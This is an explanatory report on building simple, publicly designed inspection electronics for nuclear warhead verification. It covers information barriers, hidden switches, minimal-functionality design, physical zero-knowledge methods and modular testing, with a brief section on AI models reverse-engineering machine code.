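# Building inspection electronics from simple, public and commercially bought parts so that both sides can trust them

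## Defining what the host and the inspector each need from the device

Arms control agreements often let each side check what the other has declared about its weapons, sometimes with electronic instruments. Where the inspected state has secrets to protect, both sides may have to rely on a single instrument that either of them could have altered. Engineers have worked on this problem since the late 1980s, mainly for nuclear warheads. Some have tried to make the instrument simple enough for both sides to examine completely. It has few parts and a published design, and its components are bought on the open market from sellers who aren't told what they are for. Similar devices might one day be used to check how states use AI chips and data centres, but engineers developed the approach and built prototypes for nuclear inspections.

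Suppose two states have agreed to dismantle some of their warheads. At a plant in the host state, workers wheel in a sealed container that officials declare holds a warhead. The visiting inspectors need to rule out a dummy, since a state that scraps dummies keeps its real weapons. They may not open the container, but they can measure the radiation that passes through its walls. Plutonium and uranium emit gamma rays and neutrons in a pattern that depends on the isotopes, their mass and their arrangement. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that this pattern also reveals design information that every nuclear weapon state guards closely. The inspectors therefore see only a green or red light, not the underlying data. The host owns the room and may also own the instrument, which Kouzes and Fuller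 (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, thought the most likely arrangement for sensitive items.

The host is the party whose site, weapon or computers are under inspection, and the inspector is the party that checks the host's declarations. (Papers on AI often call them Prover and Verifier.) An information barrier is the hardware and procedures that process the secret measurements and release only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Certification is how the host gains confidence that the device is safe to use near a weapon and leaks no secrets. Authentication is how the inspector gains confidence that the device reports accurately and has no hidden functions. (In computer security, authentication usually means checking a user's identity.)

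The inspector most fears a hidden switch, a concealed function that changes the device's result when a secret trigger occurs. It could be in the software, the firmware (a component's built-in program) or the circuitry. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to the circuitry of a chip or board. It can act as a hidden switch, which harms the inspector, or as a hidden leak, which harms the host.

### Attributes and templates

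How much the device must do depends on whether the two sides choose the attribute method or the template method. The attribute method checks whether the item has agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The template method compares the item's radiation signature with that of a trusted reference item. Attributes require no secret reference data, but the device has to calculate physical quantities from the radiation, and any object with the right properties passes, even if it is not a warhead. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2014) surveys how well such measurements can characterise an item whose configuration the inspector does not fully know. Templates allow a simpler detector and, according to Kütt and Glaser, measurements that take a few minutes instead of several hours. However, someone must supply a genuine reference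 warhead, perhaps one that inspectors watch being taken at random from a missile, and the stored template is itself a secret. The template method therefore simplifies the electronics but makes custody harder.

### Who holds the device last

The host needs the device to protect its secrets, and the inspector needs it to give a true result. Either need would be fairly easy to meet alone, because that side could build the device itself and let nobody else near it. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) describe the conflict that arises when one device must meet both needs. Each side wants to be the last to examine the device privately before the measurement, because whoever has it afterwards could alter it and invalidate the earlier examination. The host fears an added transmitter or memory, and the inspector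 fears a hidden switch. They disagree again after the measurement, when the inspector would like to take the device apart but the host is concerned that it has just processed weapon secrets.

In practice the host controls custody of the device. Kouzes and Fuller state that the inspector never has the last private access before a classified measurement. The standards of proof also favor the host. MacArthur and colleagues observe that the host demands total confidence, while the usual definition of authentication requires only "appropriate" confidence for the inspector. They note two things that offset this imbalance: most treaties are reciprocal, so each side acts as both host and inspector, and either side can veto a design it dislikes. These help in negotiations, but an inspector cannot use them to determine whether anyone has altered a particular device.

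MacArthur and colleagues suggest random selection. The two sides develop the device together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one copy for the measurement and at least one more to take home and examine. The host never gives up control of the copy that will measure the warhead, but it cannot know in advance which copies the inspector will take apart. The scheme works only if both sides can track every relevant copy from selection onwards. MacArthur and colleagues concede that this can be cumbersome and expensive, and that nobody understands the practicalities well. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* proposes splitting the supply instead, so that the host provides the circuits that handle secret data and the inspector provides the program that runs on them.

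The conflict is much milder at the design stage. When MacArthur and colleagues listed design principles for authentication and for certification, the two lists were nearly the same, with simplicity, open design, minimal functionality and fully inspectable components on both. Neither side wants the other to insert a "black box", an element it cannot fully understand. The host worries that an unneeded radio chip could leak information, and the inspector worries that it could receive a trigger, so both gain from leaving it out.

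### Why correct answers on test sources are not enough

Testing the device on radioactive sources with known contents catches design errors, faulty assembly and broken parts. It reveals little about a hidden switch, because a device that contains one gives correct answers until the trigger occurs, and the inspector does not know the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a single 32-bit number somewhere in the input, one of about 4.3 billion possible values. Ten thousand three-minute test measurements, each with a fresh random value, would take three weeks of continuous running and have roughly a two-in-a-million chance of hitting it. Kouzes and Fuller go further and write that functional testing "cannot reveal a selectively triggered hidden feature". A test could reveal one by chance, but an inspector cannot rely on that.

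Tests also differ from real inspections, and any difference could serve as the trigger. During a test, the device may run in open mode, which lets the inspectors see the raw data, but with a classified item it runs in closed mode. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues (2001) therefore insist in *Authentication Procedures* that the measuring system must be unable to determine which mode it is in. That is hard to arrange inside the host's building. A realistic test source would contain kilograms of nuclear material, and MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how one could be placed in the device without the host knowing which source it is.

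### What the host can do

How much effort this deserves depends on how capable and determined a cheater the designer has in mind. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) use a demanding threat model. The host may have the resources of an entire state. It has a motive to cheat, since a successful deception would let it keep a secret stock of weapons material. It also has the opportunity, because certification can involve intrusive access to the equipment, perhaps without the inspector present. Vavrek and colleagues also assume that the host can defeat most seals, locks and passwords without detection, and so can reach all of the hardware and software.

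Others start from milder assumptions. MacArthur and colleagues assume that both states are committed to the agreement, officially and unofficially, and leave aside the case where one is not. Kouzes and Fuller put more trust in physical protection, because a host that wants to open a sealed enclosure under a video camera has to defeat the seal and the camera at the same time. If seals hold, a fairly complicated device that the inspector has examined once may stay trustworthy for years. Otherwise, the inspector has to be able to check the device again, quickly and thoroughly, after every period in which the host had it alone. It is better to design for the harsher model, because the states with the most to hide from a warhead inspection also have the most skilled laboratories. The same model applies to the inspector's side, since a host has to assume that a foreign intelligence service has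 worked on any equipment the inspector brings.

### What treaties have accepted so far

States have accepted very little radiation measurement in practice. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, relied on a simple neutron detector. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, the detector was used to check whether an object on a missile or bomber was non-nuclear, as the host had declared. A neutron count below an agreed threshold confirmed the declaration. Because such a count contains no information about how a weapon works, the detector did not need to conceal a warhead's signature.

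*A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) reports that this is the only radiation detector ever used in a treaty limiting nuclear weapons. Inspectors used it earlier, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, to count the warheads in missile launch canisters. The count distinguished permitted SS-25 missiles, which carried one warhead, from banned SS-20s, which carried three. Nobody used the detector to confirm that a warhead was genuine, and no treaty has ever allowed a measurement for that purpose.

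Even this simple instrument required an elaborate procedure. When the inspector supplied the equipment, it first had to hand over a sample of each model and wait up to 30 days for the host's permission. It could then bring one to three sets to each point of entry. The host's experts had eight hours to take the sets partly apart without damaging them, while the inspector's representatives watched. Between visits the sets stayed on the host's territory in tamper-proof containers. When the inspectors arrived, they examined the containers, chose a set and checked that it worked. They began with two readings of background radiation and took a third if the two differed by more than 30 percent of their average. These checks were meant to detect a broken detector, and Vavrek and colleagues note that the procedure included little or no testing for tampering with the software of the counter's microcontroller.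 Both sides could accept that for a simple neutron count, but a device that has to recognise a warhead does far more processing and so has more places for a hidden function.

Kütt and Glaser judged in 2019 that, after thirty years of research and development, nobody had successfully demonstrated a viable inspection system with an information barrier. To be viable, a system had to give the inspector high confidence in the result without the host objecting to measurements on classified items. The judgement still holds, and Vavrek and colleagues called authentication an open problem in 2024. The most interesting recent progress is a detector called COGNIZANT, described in a final summary report by Marleau (2025), which tries to do without a conventional information barrier. The detector sits between two items, inside a rotating mask with one half the inverse of the other. If the items are identical,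 the count stays the same at every angle, apart from random noise, and discloses nothing about their shape.

In August 2025 the team took two prototypes to Pantex, an American nuclear weapons plant, and measured two mock weapon assemblies there. Both prototypes could tell matching items from different ones. However, this was an American trial on American objects, so it does not show that a rival state would consent to the method. The method also needs one trusted warhead to start the chain of comparisons. In the procedure the team demonstrated in the laboratory, the inspectors saw only whether the count had crossed an upper or lower limit. They would still have to trust the counter, though it is much simpler to check than a computer.

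There is also no treaty in which to use such a device. New START expired on 5 February 2026, and Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that no negotiations on new limits were under way. In late September the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). No treaty has ever called for an information barrier, so the long absence of an accepted one is weaker evidence against the technology than it looks. Kütt and Glaser nonetheless trace the deadlock to a lack of trust in the electronics that process the data, a problem engineers can work on.

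### Few parts, a public design and anonymous purchases

The design principle examined in the following sections has three parts, and each deals with a different threat.

Using few parts makes it harder to hide a function inside ordinary complexity. Any unused feature or spare block of memory could conceal one, so the inspector has to pay someone to check it. Kouzes and Fuller call extraneous functionality "extremely expensive" for this reason, and suggest that an older processor may be preferable to a newer, faster one. The lower performance is tolerable for a warhead measurement that a 1970s processor can handle, but may not be for other tasks.

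A public design lets others look for functions that a designer has put in on purpose. MacArthur and colleagues ask for documentation detailed enough that an independent party could replicate the system. Publishing it lets anyone with the skill examine the design, including states and researchers with no stake in the result, rather than only the two governments. It also gives the inspector a reference to compare with the real device. This comparison is essential because the device in the room may not match its schematic.

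Buying parts anonymously on the commercial market makes it harder to tamper with the parts meant for one particular device. A saboteur who learns that a certain batch of converters will go into a warhead inspection system can alter that batch. Without that knowledge, the saboteur would have to alter a whole production run and hope that no other customer noticed. Kouzes and Fuller proposed an "anonymous buy" for mass-market software, so that the inspector could compare a copy from the open market with the one installed in the device. If the host buys the parts, even anonymously, it can still alter them afterwards, and the inspector gains nothing unless it has bought its own copies for comparison.

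If a host swaps a chip during its hours alone with the finished device, the three measures can make the swap easier to find, though they do not prevent it. They give the inspector a short parts list, a published drawing and independently bought samples to check the device against.

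## Removing every function the measurement does not need

A designer keeps the parts list short mainly by leaving out features that an ordinary instrument would have. The most detailed advice on what to leave out comes from a joint project at Mayak, where Russia planned to store plutonium from dismantled weapons and American inspectors planned to measure a sample of the canisters. Russia would build the instruments itself to be sure they leaked no secrets, so the Americans had to settle in advance which designs they would be able to check. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001) at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States set out rules for this in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*. They remark that if an inspector cannot establish the instrument's credibility, it would be cheaper to trust the host's declaration about the canisters.

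### What to leave out, and why

Inspection hardware should have no functions that the measurement does not need. For example, a multichannel analyser sorts the pulses from a radiation detector by energy to build a spectrum, and some models can hold several spectra in separate memory buffers. This is convenient in a laboratory, but in an inspection the analyser could pass on an old spectrum of genuine plutonium instead of the one it had just measured. Geelhood and colleagues therefore require the device to clear every buffer before each measurement, unless the designer has disabled all but one. They also prefer "dumb" hardware, such as a backup power supply that cannot communicate, and advise against adding a video card where a serial port already on the processor board can drive a display.

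Sometimes a whole computer can be removed. An American demonstration system from 2000 used a separate computer to compare the results with the agreed thresholds. Geelhood and colleagues point out that one of the analysis computers could have run this short program, which would have spared the inspector from checking another machine's startup code and operating system.

A trigger could enter through an unused port. A small single-board computer typically has connectors for floppy and hard disks, which an inspection instrument does not use. Geelhood and colleagues want the designer to ground the lines to these connectors or hold them at a constant voltage, so that no other component can control them. They want unused interrupts (signals that make a processor break off its current task) handled the same way and also blocked in software.

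Inputs that the device does need can also carry signals from the host. The host's operator could encode a signal in the length of a button press, so the button should set a flip-flop, a circuit that holds a single bit. The processor can then detect only that someone has pressed the button. The interval between two presses could still carry a message, so the two sides have to agree on the timing. The host also controls the weight of a canister and the number on its bar code, which are inputs too.

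Spare memory could contain a program that nobody has examined, or stored data that could replace a real measurement. The best remedy is a memory chip of the right size. If the chip is larger than necessary, the designer can disable the address lines that reach the unused part, or fill that part with a value that nobody can overwrite without first erasing a whole block. The program should sit in memory that can be written only once, and the processor should run it from there. If the device copied the program to ordinary memory before running it, something could alter it during the copying.

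The rules for circuit boards exist because time is short during a joint inspection. An inspector can compare a printed board with a photograph, but on a hand-wired board someone has to trace each wire with a meter, which the host may not allow. Geelhood and colleagues prefer boards with only two conducting layers, so that the inspector can photograph every connection from one side or the other. They also advise against chips with contacts hidden underneath. Such boards are larger than modern ones, but equipment in a storage building does not need to be small.

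The guidelines are strictest about operating systems, which Geelhood and colleagues regard as generally impossible to authenticate. Windows is far too complex, has undocumented features and comes without source code, and corruption of it would be "essentially undetectable". They prefer a measurement program that starts on its own when the power comes on. Linux is better than MS-DOS because anyone can read its source code, but the host should still strip out features such as networking.

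All of this rests on engineering judgement rather than experiments. When Geelhood and colleagues wrote, the United States had no prototype of an information-barrier system that an inspector could authenticate. The rules also conflict in places. For example, an inspector can check the contents of a memory chip by entering a number, from which the device calculates a short string that depends on the number and the entire contents. The inspector then compares this string with the one from a trusted copy. This check requires a keyboard and a text display, which the measurement does not need.

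Removing diagnostic functions also makes accidental faults harder to find. The team for the 2000 demonstration found it difficult to debug software behind an information barrier. Geelhood and colleagues suggest a recorder or display that can be unplugged before classified measurements. This is sensible, but its connector is another port to secure.

### A plutonium instrument on one board

In *Designing Minimum Functionality Attribute Measurement Hardware*, Karpius and Williams applied the same thinking to an instrument at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They were reacting to the Next Generation Attribute Measurement System (2005–2008; White 2012, *Review of Prior U.S. Attribute Measurement Systems*). That system relied heavily on commercial products whose unused functions became a serious obstacle to authentication.

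The paper by Karpius and Williams is undated, but it probably dates from 2009 or soon after. It cites a physics article from 2009, although the file name of an archived copy contains the year 1999. Both men also co-wrote the *Third-Generation Attribute Measurement System Conceptual Design Report* (Dale, DeSimone and colleagues, 2009), which the laboratory produced for the same sponsor.

The instrument designed by Karpius and Williams has to determine whether a sealed container holds at least an agreed mass of plutonium and whether that plutonium is the kind used in weapons, which contains little plutonium-240. They assume the detectors and their preamplifiers are separate, commercially available units, and they put everything else on a single circuit board.

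Neutrons provide the information about mass. Some plutonium isotopes, chiefly plutonium-240, split spontaneously and release several neutrons at nearly the same moment. Neutrons that reach the detectors almost together are therefore likely to come from the same fission. The quantity that the instrument has to find is an effective mass, the amount of plutonium-240 that would give the same rate of coincidences as all the even-numbered isotopes together:

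m(effective) = 2.52 × m(238) + m(240) + 1.68 × m(242)

Here m(238), m(240) and m(242) are the masses of the three isotopes. The effective mass, combined with the isotopic composition from the gamma-ray measurement, gives the total mass of plutonium.

Counting the coincidences needs no software. Each detected neutron produces an electrical pulse, and the pulses enter a shift register, a chain of flip-flops that passes its contents one step along at every tick of a clock. The chain holds the pulses from a short, recent period. When a new pulse arrives, the circuit counts the others in the chain and adds the result to a running tally. It separates accidental coincidences from true ones statistically. The final output is three numbers, the rates of single, double and triple counts.

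Karpius and Williams propose building the register from 7400-series chips, standard parts that each contain a few logic gates or flip-flops. Adders and counters from the same series can keep the tally. Karpius and Williams concede that calculating the three rates from the tally takes more elaborate circuitry, but they cite a portable neutron counter described in 1994 that did this with logic circuits alone. The chips would be fast enough, since a shift register can handle several hundred thousand pulses per second without losing any, and a plutonium item should produce far fewer.

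The gamma-ray side measures the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. A general-purpose spectrometer records a wide range of energies because its owner may want to identify any radioactive substance. This instrument needs only the region from about 630 to 670 kiloelectronvolts (keV), where plutonium-240 has a line at 642 keV and plutonium-239 has one at 646. The ratio of the numbers of atoms is then:

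N(240) / N(239) = [A(642) / A(646)] × [T(240) / T(239)] × [B(646) / B(642)]

A is the area of a peak in the spectrum, T is the half-life of the isotope, and B is the branching ratio, the share of decays that produce that gamma ray. The half-lives and branching ratios are constants that the designer can fix in the program. Normally the formula would include another factor to correct for the detector's efficiency and for absorption in the material around the plutonium, which both vary with gamma-ray energy. Karpius and Williams chose two lines so close in energy that this factor is almost exactly one, so they can leave it out and the instrument only has to measure two areas.

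The program measures the peaks with simple arithmetic. It first finds the 662 keV peak of americium-241, which is present in aged plutonium, and uses it to fix the energy scale. It then adds up the counts in a set region around each peak and subtracts a background estimated from the regions on either side. The 646 keV peak has no overlapping lines, but the 642 keV peak overlaps with weaker lines of plutonium-239 and americium-241. The program can calculate the size of these lines from the branching ratios and subtract them too. Standard analysis programs fit curves to the whole region, which takes much more computation.

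For the electronics, Karpius and Williams started from an analyser Los Alamos developed in the early 1990s. It had adjustable amplification, two filter settings, two spectrum sizes and three serial ports. They would remove the adjustments and hardwire the required settings, with 512 channels to cover the region and leave some room for drift. A fixed window also suits the host, because the instrument never stores the rest of the spectrum.

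### Where the simplification stopped

The neutron calculation was the first obstacle. Three unknowns affect the rates of single, double and triple counts: the effective mass, the extra fissions that neutrons cause inside the item, and the neutrons that come from other nuclear reactions. To separate them, the program must solve three equations, which involves dividing numbers that are not whole. This requires floating-point arithmetic, in which the processor stores each number as a string of digits and the position of the point. The simplest processors work only with whole numbers, so the designer must add either a special circuit or a library of software routines.

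Karpius and Williams tried to avoid floating-point arithmetic by starting from the acceptable range of effective mass and working back to the corresponding ranges of the three rates, which they could have calculated in advance and stored. But the equations are not linear, and the resulting conditions were as complicated as the equations they were meant to replace. In the gamma-ray program, they could not easily convert the branching ratios to whole numbers without losing accuracy. They eventually accepted floating-point arithmetic and put it in the processor's circuitry rather than in a software library.

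This failed attempt does not prove that the task is impossible. A processor can represent any fraction closely enough with whole numbers if it uses enough digits, though this makes the calculations longer. The attribute method also contributes to the difficulty. An instrument that compares an item with a template does not have to work out a mass, so it can avoid these equations.

The amplifier also limited how far the design could be simplified. Pulses from the preamplifier die away slowly, so a new one often arrives on the tail of the last, and a filter has to shorten them. If the filter is too crude, its output does not return properly to zero between pulses, and the peaks in the spectrum become wider and lopsided. This can ruin the measurement when lines are only four keV apart. The design uses a germanium detector, despite its expense and need for cooling, because it can separate such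 lines.

Cheaper sodium iodide detectors can work with a simple amplifier because their peaks are already too broad to show this detail, and earlier template systems used these detectors successfully. For germanium, the designer can combine good electronics with a simple program or simple electronics with a more advanced program. Either option leaves some complexity, so the choice should depend on whether an inspector can more easily check the electronics or the program.

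Karpius and Williams tested their gamma-ray program against FRAM, an advanced analysis program from the same laboratory. They used four data sets, covering plutonium with low and high proportions of plutonium-240, each with good and poor counting statistics. The two programs gave comparable results, which is encouraging for so simple a method, but Karpius and Williams call the testing limited. It also covered only the arithmetic, because the program was written in C++ and the board was still a proposal. The tests did not establish how much a stripped-down amplifier would blur the peaks.

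Requirements also tend to grow. *Concepts for the Measurements Subsystems of the Third Generation Attributes Measurement System* (2012) describes a follow-on project that addressed authentication throughout the design, as Karpius and Williams had urged. The project was also supposed to measure highly enriched uranium and high explosives in addition to plutonium. The fixed window from 630 to 670 keV is useless for either of the added materials, so a device that covers all three needs more circuits and more code. Each attribute that negotiators add therefore gives both sides more to inspect.

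### Whether hardware is easier to check than software

Their Los Alamos colleagues DeSimone, Thron and MacArthur (2009) argued the opposite in *Minimum Functionality Attribute Measurement System-Software Implementation*. They proposed digitising the signals as early as possible and leaving the rest to a program. Their neutron counter would record the time of every pulse, and software would then imitate the shift register. The program could detect a failed detector tube or an extra signal fed into a tube's cable. Developers could change settings without unsoldering parts. The drawback is that this method produces much more data. At 150,000 pulses per second, a 100-second measurement fills a file of about 100 megabytes, whereas the shift register produces three numbers.

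The flexibility is most valuable during development, and a designer can give it up afterward. Karpius and Williams themselves suggest a reconfigurable chip for the prototype of their neutron counter. DeSimone and colleagues make the stronger point that two parties with the same program can compare their copies bit by bit, while there is no equally easy way to compare two chips. But matching copies can still contain the same hidden function, so someone has to understand at least one copy completely.

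Reverse engineering means working out what a finished product does without relying on its maker's description. Karpius and Williams claim that it costs less for hardware than for software, but they give no prices for either. Patent lawyers and chipmakers' competitors pay many companies to dissect chips and reconstruct their circuit diagrams. The work is laborious, but the effort grows only in proportion to the number of components. Karpius and Williams write that people "essentially never" reconstructed a program by hand from its machine code, except as undergraduate computer science coursework. Analysts of computer viruses also did it, but slowly and for short pieces of code.

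An inspector cannot avoid the problem by reading the source code instead, because the compiler, which translates source code into the machine code that the processor runs, can add something on the way. Karpius and Williams recall a demonstration that Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in 1984. His compiler inserted a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program. When it translated a new compiler, it inserted the code for doing the same, so the alteration survived even when the source code of both programs was clean. Karpius and Williams therefore prefer short programs in assembly language, which corresponds almost directly to machine code.

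Analysing machine code now takes far less work because of AI. In February 2026, AI was still unreliable for finding hidden functions. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) reported in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* that the best model they tried passed 49 percent of their tests. Later models did much better on small programs. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two compact programs that 48 people had previously analysed. Three of the models understood the programs as well as the ten best humans. They took about eleven minutes per program, while the humans had taken 75 minutes for one and 47 for the other.

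The closest evidence for a device of this kind comes from Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. They wrote 19 programs from scratch, averaging about 17,000 lines, so that no model could have seen them in training, and asked models to work out what the compiled versions did. The tasks included taking control of a locked chip through its firmware and triggering hidden game behaviours that normal play would never reach. With its safeguards off, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88 percent of the cases at the first attempt and 99 percent within four. For comparison, the team also tested a program of only 1,100 lines, and two older models solved every version of it for at most $1.60 and within seven minutes.

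A minimal instrument probably needs a program nearer to the smaller size. No laboratory can strip and photograph a chip for $1.60, so the claim that hardware is cheaper no longer holds for short programs. Large programs remain harder. Doria and colleagues examined 4,000 real programs and found that between 2 and 39 percent, depending on the type, were too long even for a model that can read a million tokens (word fragments) at once. The old advice to keep the code short is therefore still good.

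Even when an answer costs little, an inspector still has to judge how far to rely on it. Spence and colleagues had a grader with the correct solution, which an inspector would not have. Of GPT-6 Astra's 1,048 attempts, 126 failed to earn full marks, and Spence and colleagues treat picking out the right attempt as an unsolved problem. The models in their game tasks also had the information that hidden behaviours existed. An inspector has to decide whether there are any, and a model that finds none may have missed one.

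Deliberately scrambling the code raised costs and defeated most of the weaker models, but that matters less here because rules requiring plain, documented software would make scrambling itself grounds for rejecting the device. The public version of GPT-6 Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of the 262 test cases, largely because its safeguards made it refuse, so an inspectorate would need special access.

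Karpius and Williams's warning about third-party tools applies even more to AI than to compilers, because nobody can fully examine a large model. An inspector can reduce the risk by using several models from different developers and asking each for an annotated reconstruction that a person can check line by line, which is feasible for a thousand lines. With this precaution, a short program is now a reasonable alternative to extensive custom logic. Plain logic chips still have the advantage that nobody can change their function by rewriting a memory. A host that wants to alter them during its hours alone with the device has to replace a part or the wiring.

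### Keeping the secret out of the electronics

Even a simple circuit handles secret data. In *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information*, Padilla tried to reduce the amount with a device that scores each gamma ray as it arrives: plus one for an energy that the expected isotopes emit, minus one for an unwanted energy and zero for the rest. The device keeps only the running total, so it never produces a spectrum. Accuracy exceeded 80 percent for two test isotopes, but the false positive rate for one of them, barium-133, was close to 40 percent in most of the tested conditions. False positives are the most serious error for an inspector because they let the wrong object pass.

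A group at Princeton decided to remove the electronics from the secret part of the measurement. Philippe, Glaser and colleagues, in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), argued that even thoroughly dissecting a chip might not reveal tampering. They cited a hardware trojan that changes the chemical treatment of the silicon but not its visible layout. They considered it undetectable at the time.

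Their alternative is a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof, a method from cryptography for proving a claim without revealing anything else. They explain it with marbles. The host has two cups and wants to prove that they contain the same number of marbles without disclosing the number. It prepares two buckets, each with 100 marbles minus that number. The inspector chooses which cup to pour into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If the host is honest, both buckets hold 100 marbles and the inspector doesn't learn how many were in the cups. If the cups differ, the host can adjust the buckets to compensate, but it has to guess which cup will go into which bucket. It fails at least half the time, so over five rounds the inspector has about a 97 percent chance of catching it.

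In the real measurement, a generator sends neutrons through the warhead towards an array of bubble detectors, which are vials of gel containing tiny droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay, so the vial stores the count without any circuit. Beforehand, the host secretly loads each vial with enough bubbles to bring the count expected from a genuine warhead up to an agreed total. After the exposure, every vial should show that same total, apart from random variation. The variation doesn't reveal the warhead's own count either, because the sum of two random counts of this type follows a distribution that depends only on their combined average. The neutron source still contains electronics, but it holds no secrets, so the inspector can study it at length.

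This removes the hidden switch from the measurement but requires the inspector to trust a preparation they cannot watch. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) confirms that the inspector is absent while the host loads the vials. Peter Marleau of Sandia National Laboratories objected, in Sandia's *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017), that an inspector who loses control of so much of the process will find it hard to trust the result.

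The objection is fair but somewhat overstated, because the inspector chooses at random which set of vials goes with which item and can examine the vials afterwards, since an honest measurement leaves nothing secret in them. The protection now depends on that choice being truly random and on nobody exchanging the vials after it, which people can observe more easily than the inside of a chip. The host also takes a risk, because if it mixes up two sets, the vials may show an image of its warhead.

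Marleau's own solution was CONFIDANTE, an earlier detector that compares two items through a rotating mask, as COGNIZANT does. Nothing has to be loaded in advance, so the inspector can control the detector and watch the data as they arrive. In a first test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, CONFIDANTE correctly found that two identical plutonium dioxide hemispheres matched and that two different objects did not.

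Here the risk falls on the host, because if the items are slightly misaligned, the count can reveal their outlines to an inspector who is watching live. The team suggested reducing the data to a single number from which nobody can recover the original data, but a circuit would then have to calculate that number out of the inspector's sight, and that circuit would again be a small information barrier. The host also has to make sure that the inspector's equipment contains only one detector, since a second one elsewhere might measure an item without the cancellation.

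*Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes another method, in which physical processes scramble the information before it reaches any detector. The paper reports testing the method in computer simulations and leaves for later work how small differences between warheads of the same type would affect it.

Like the template method, all of these comparisons depend on a "golden" warhead that both sides accept as genuine. If the host passes off a dummy as the golden warhead, every identical dummy will also pass.

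## Dividing the device into modules that can be tested separately

Removing functions makes a device smaller, but even a small device can have far too many possible memory states to test completely. The state space of a device is the set of all combinations of values that its memory and registers (the small stores inside a chip) can hold. A device with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states, so every added bit doubles the number.

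A 4-bit counter has 16 states. If it has one input for counting and another for resetting, a tester can put it in each state and check what happens for each of the four input combinations, which makes 64 cases. At a million tests per second, going through the states of a 32-bit module takes 72 minutes, and a 64-bit module would take more than half a million years. Even a kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits, so the number of its states is 2,467 digits long.

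Manufacturers test memory chips by writing patterns to the cells and reading them back. The number of steps is practical because they assume that each cell works independently of nearly all the others. This assumption is reasonable for manufacturing faults but not for sabotage, since a saboteur can make a chip misbehave only when it holds one particular combination of contents.

### How division reduces the number of tests

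Suppose a device has 64 bits of memory, divided among eight modules of 8 bits each. The whole device has about 1.8 × 10^19 states, but each module has only 256, so testing the modules one at a time means checking 2,048 states, plus the combinations of inputs. This works only if each module's behaviour depends solely on its own contents and its specified inputs. An undeclared connection between two modules would create a pair with 65,536 joint states, and separate tests would cover only 512.

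Some real parts are simple enough to test exhaustively. Esch, Desimone and Lakis (2016), in *Preliminary report for using X-rays as verification and authentication tool*, photographed chips from the electronics of a portal monitor, a radiation detector that stands beside a doorway. One chip contained four AND gates with eight inputs in total and no memory, so 256 tests cover everything the chip is supposed to do. The photographs also show a small microcontroller, a complete computer on one chip, whose memory makes exhaustive testing infeasible.

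Even a complete test covers only the memory that the tester knows about. A counter with 20 undeclared bits of memory could pass all 64 cases and start to miscount after a million pulses. The tester therefore also needs a physical inspection to rule out extra circuitry.

### Why trusted modules can combine badly

In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz says an inspector needs to know whether the data are correct, which is a question about each piece of equipment, and whether they are complete, which is a question about the whole system. Every module could process its input perfectly even if half of the detector's pulses were lost between modules.

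The host has a similar problem, because modules that each work as agreed can still leak a secret when combined. Reinhardt, Hamel and colleagues calculated such a leak for an imaginary treaty item in *Information Theoretic Metric of Verification System Performance*. The item contains caesium-137 and either cobalt-60 or yttrium-88, and the host wants to conceal which of the two it is. A detector counts gamma rays between 579 and 735 keV, and the information barrier reports only "valid" or "invalid", depending on whether the count lies within an agreed range.

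The identity of the second isotope carries at most one bit of information. With a badly chosen range, the single word from the barrier could reveal nearly 0.8 of that bit in the worst case, when the inspector's prior knowledge makes the answer as revealing as possible. For example, an inspector who already knew that the container held either a genuine item with cobalt or a particular fake with yttrium would learn the isotope from the word "valid". A narrower range leaked very little and still helped the inspector recognise genuine items. Reinhardt and colleagues warn that this result depends on the detector and the objects, so the two sides would have to repeat the calculation for every new combination of modules.

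### Sandia's six types of module

Polack and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories turned the idea into a general design in 2020. Two earlier Sandia instruments, TRIS for templates and TRADS for plutonium attributes, used the same specially designed processor, which kept secret and non-secret processing apart. But Polack and colleagues note that earlier projects often let an off-the-shelf processor or embedded computer both control the instrument and analyse its data. Each project also built an instrument for one measurement, which a future treaty might not permit. Negotiations move too fast for engineers to develop a new instrument every time a position changes, so a stock of modules that both sides already trust would be valuable.

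The team compared TRIS, TRADS, the neutron version of the rotating-mask detector (CONFIDANTE) and an American emergency-response neutron counter called MC-15. All four produce a histogram (the number of events in each of several ranges) and then analyse it, so the team could divide them all into the same six types of module.

| Module | Task |
|---|---|
| Power supply | Powers the device |
| Detector | Turns radiation into electrical pulses |
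| Signal conditioning | Shapes the pulses and rejects those that are too small or too large |
| Histogram builder | Sorts the pulses into ranges and counts them |
| Processor | Compares the histogram with a template or threshold |
| Output | Displays only the agreed result |

Each module must have a simple function with defined inputs and outputs. It must also have its own controls and need nothing from the other modules except data from the one before it. Data and signals must travel only from the detector towards the output.

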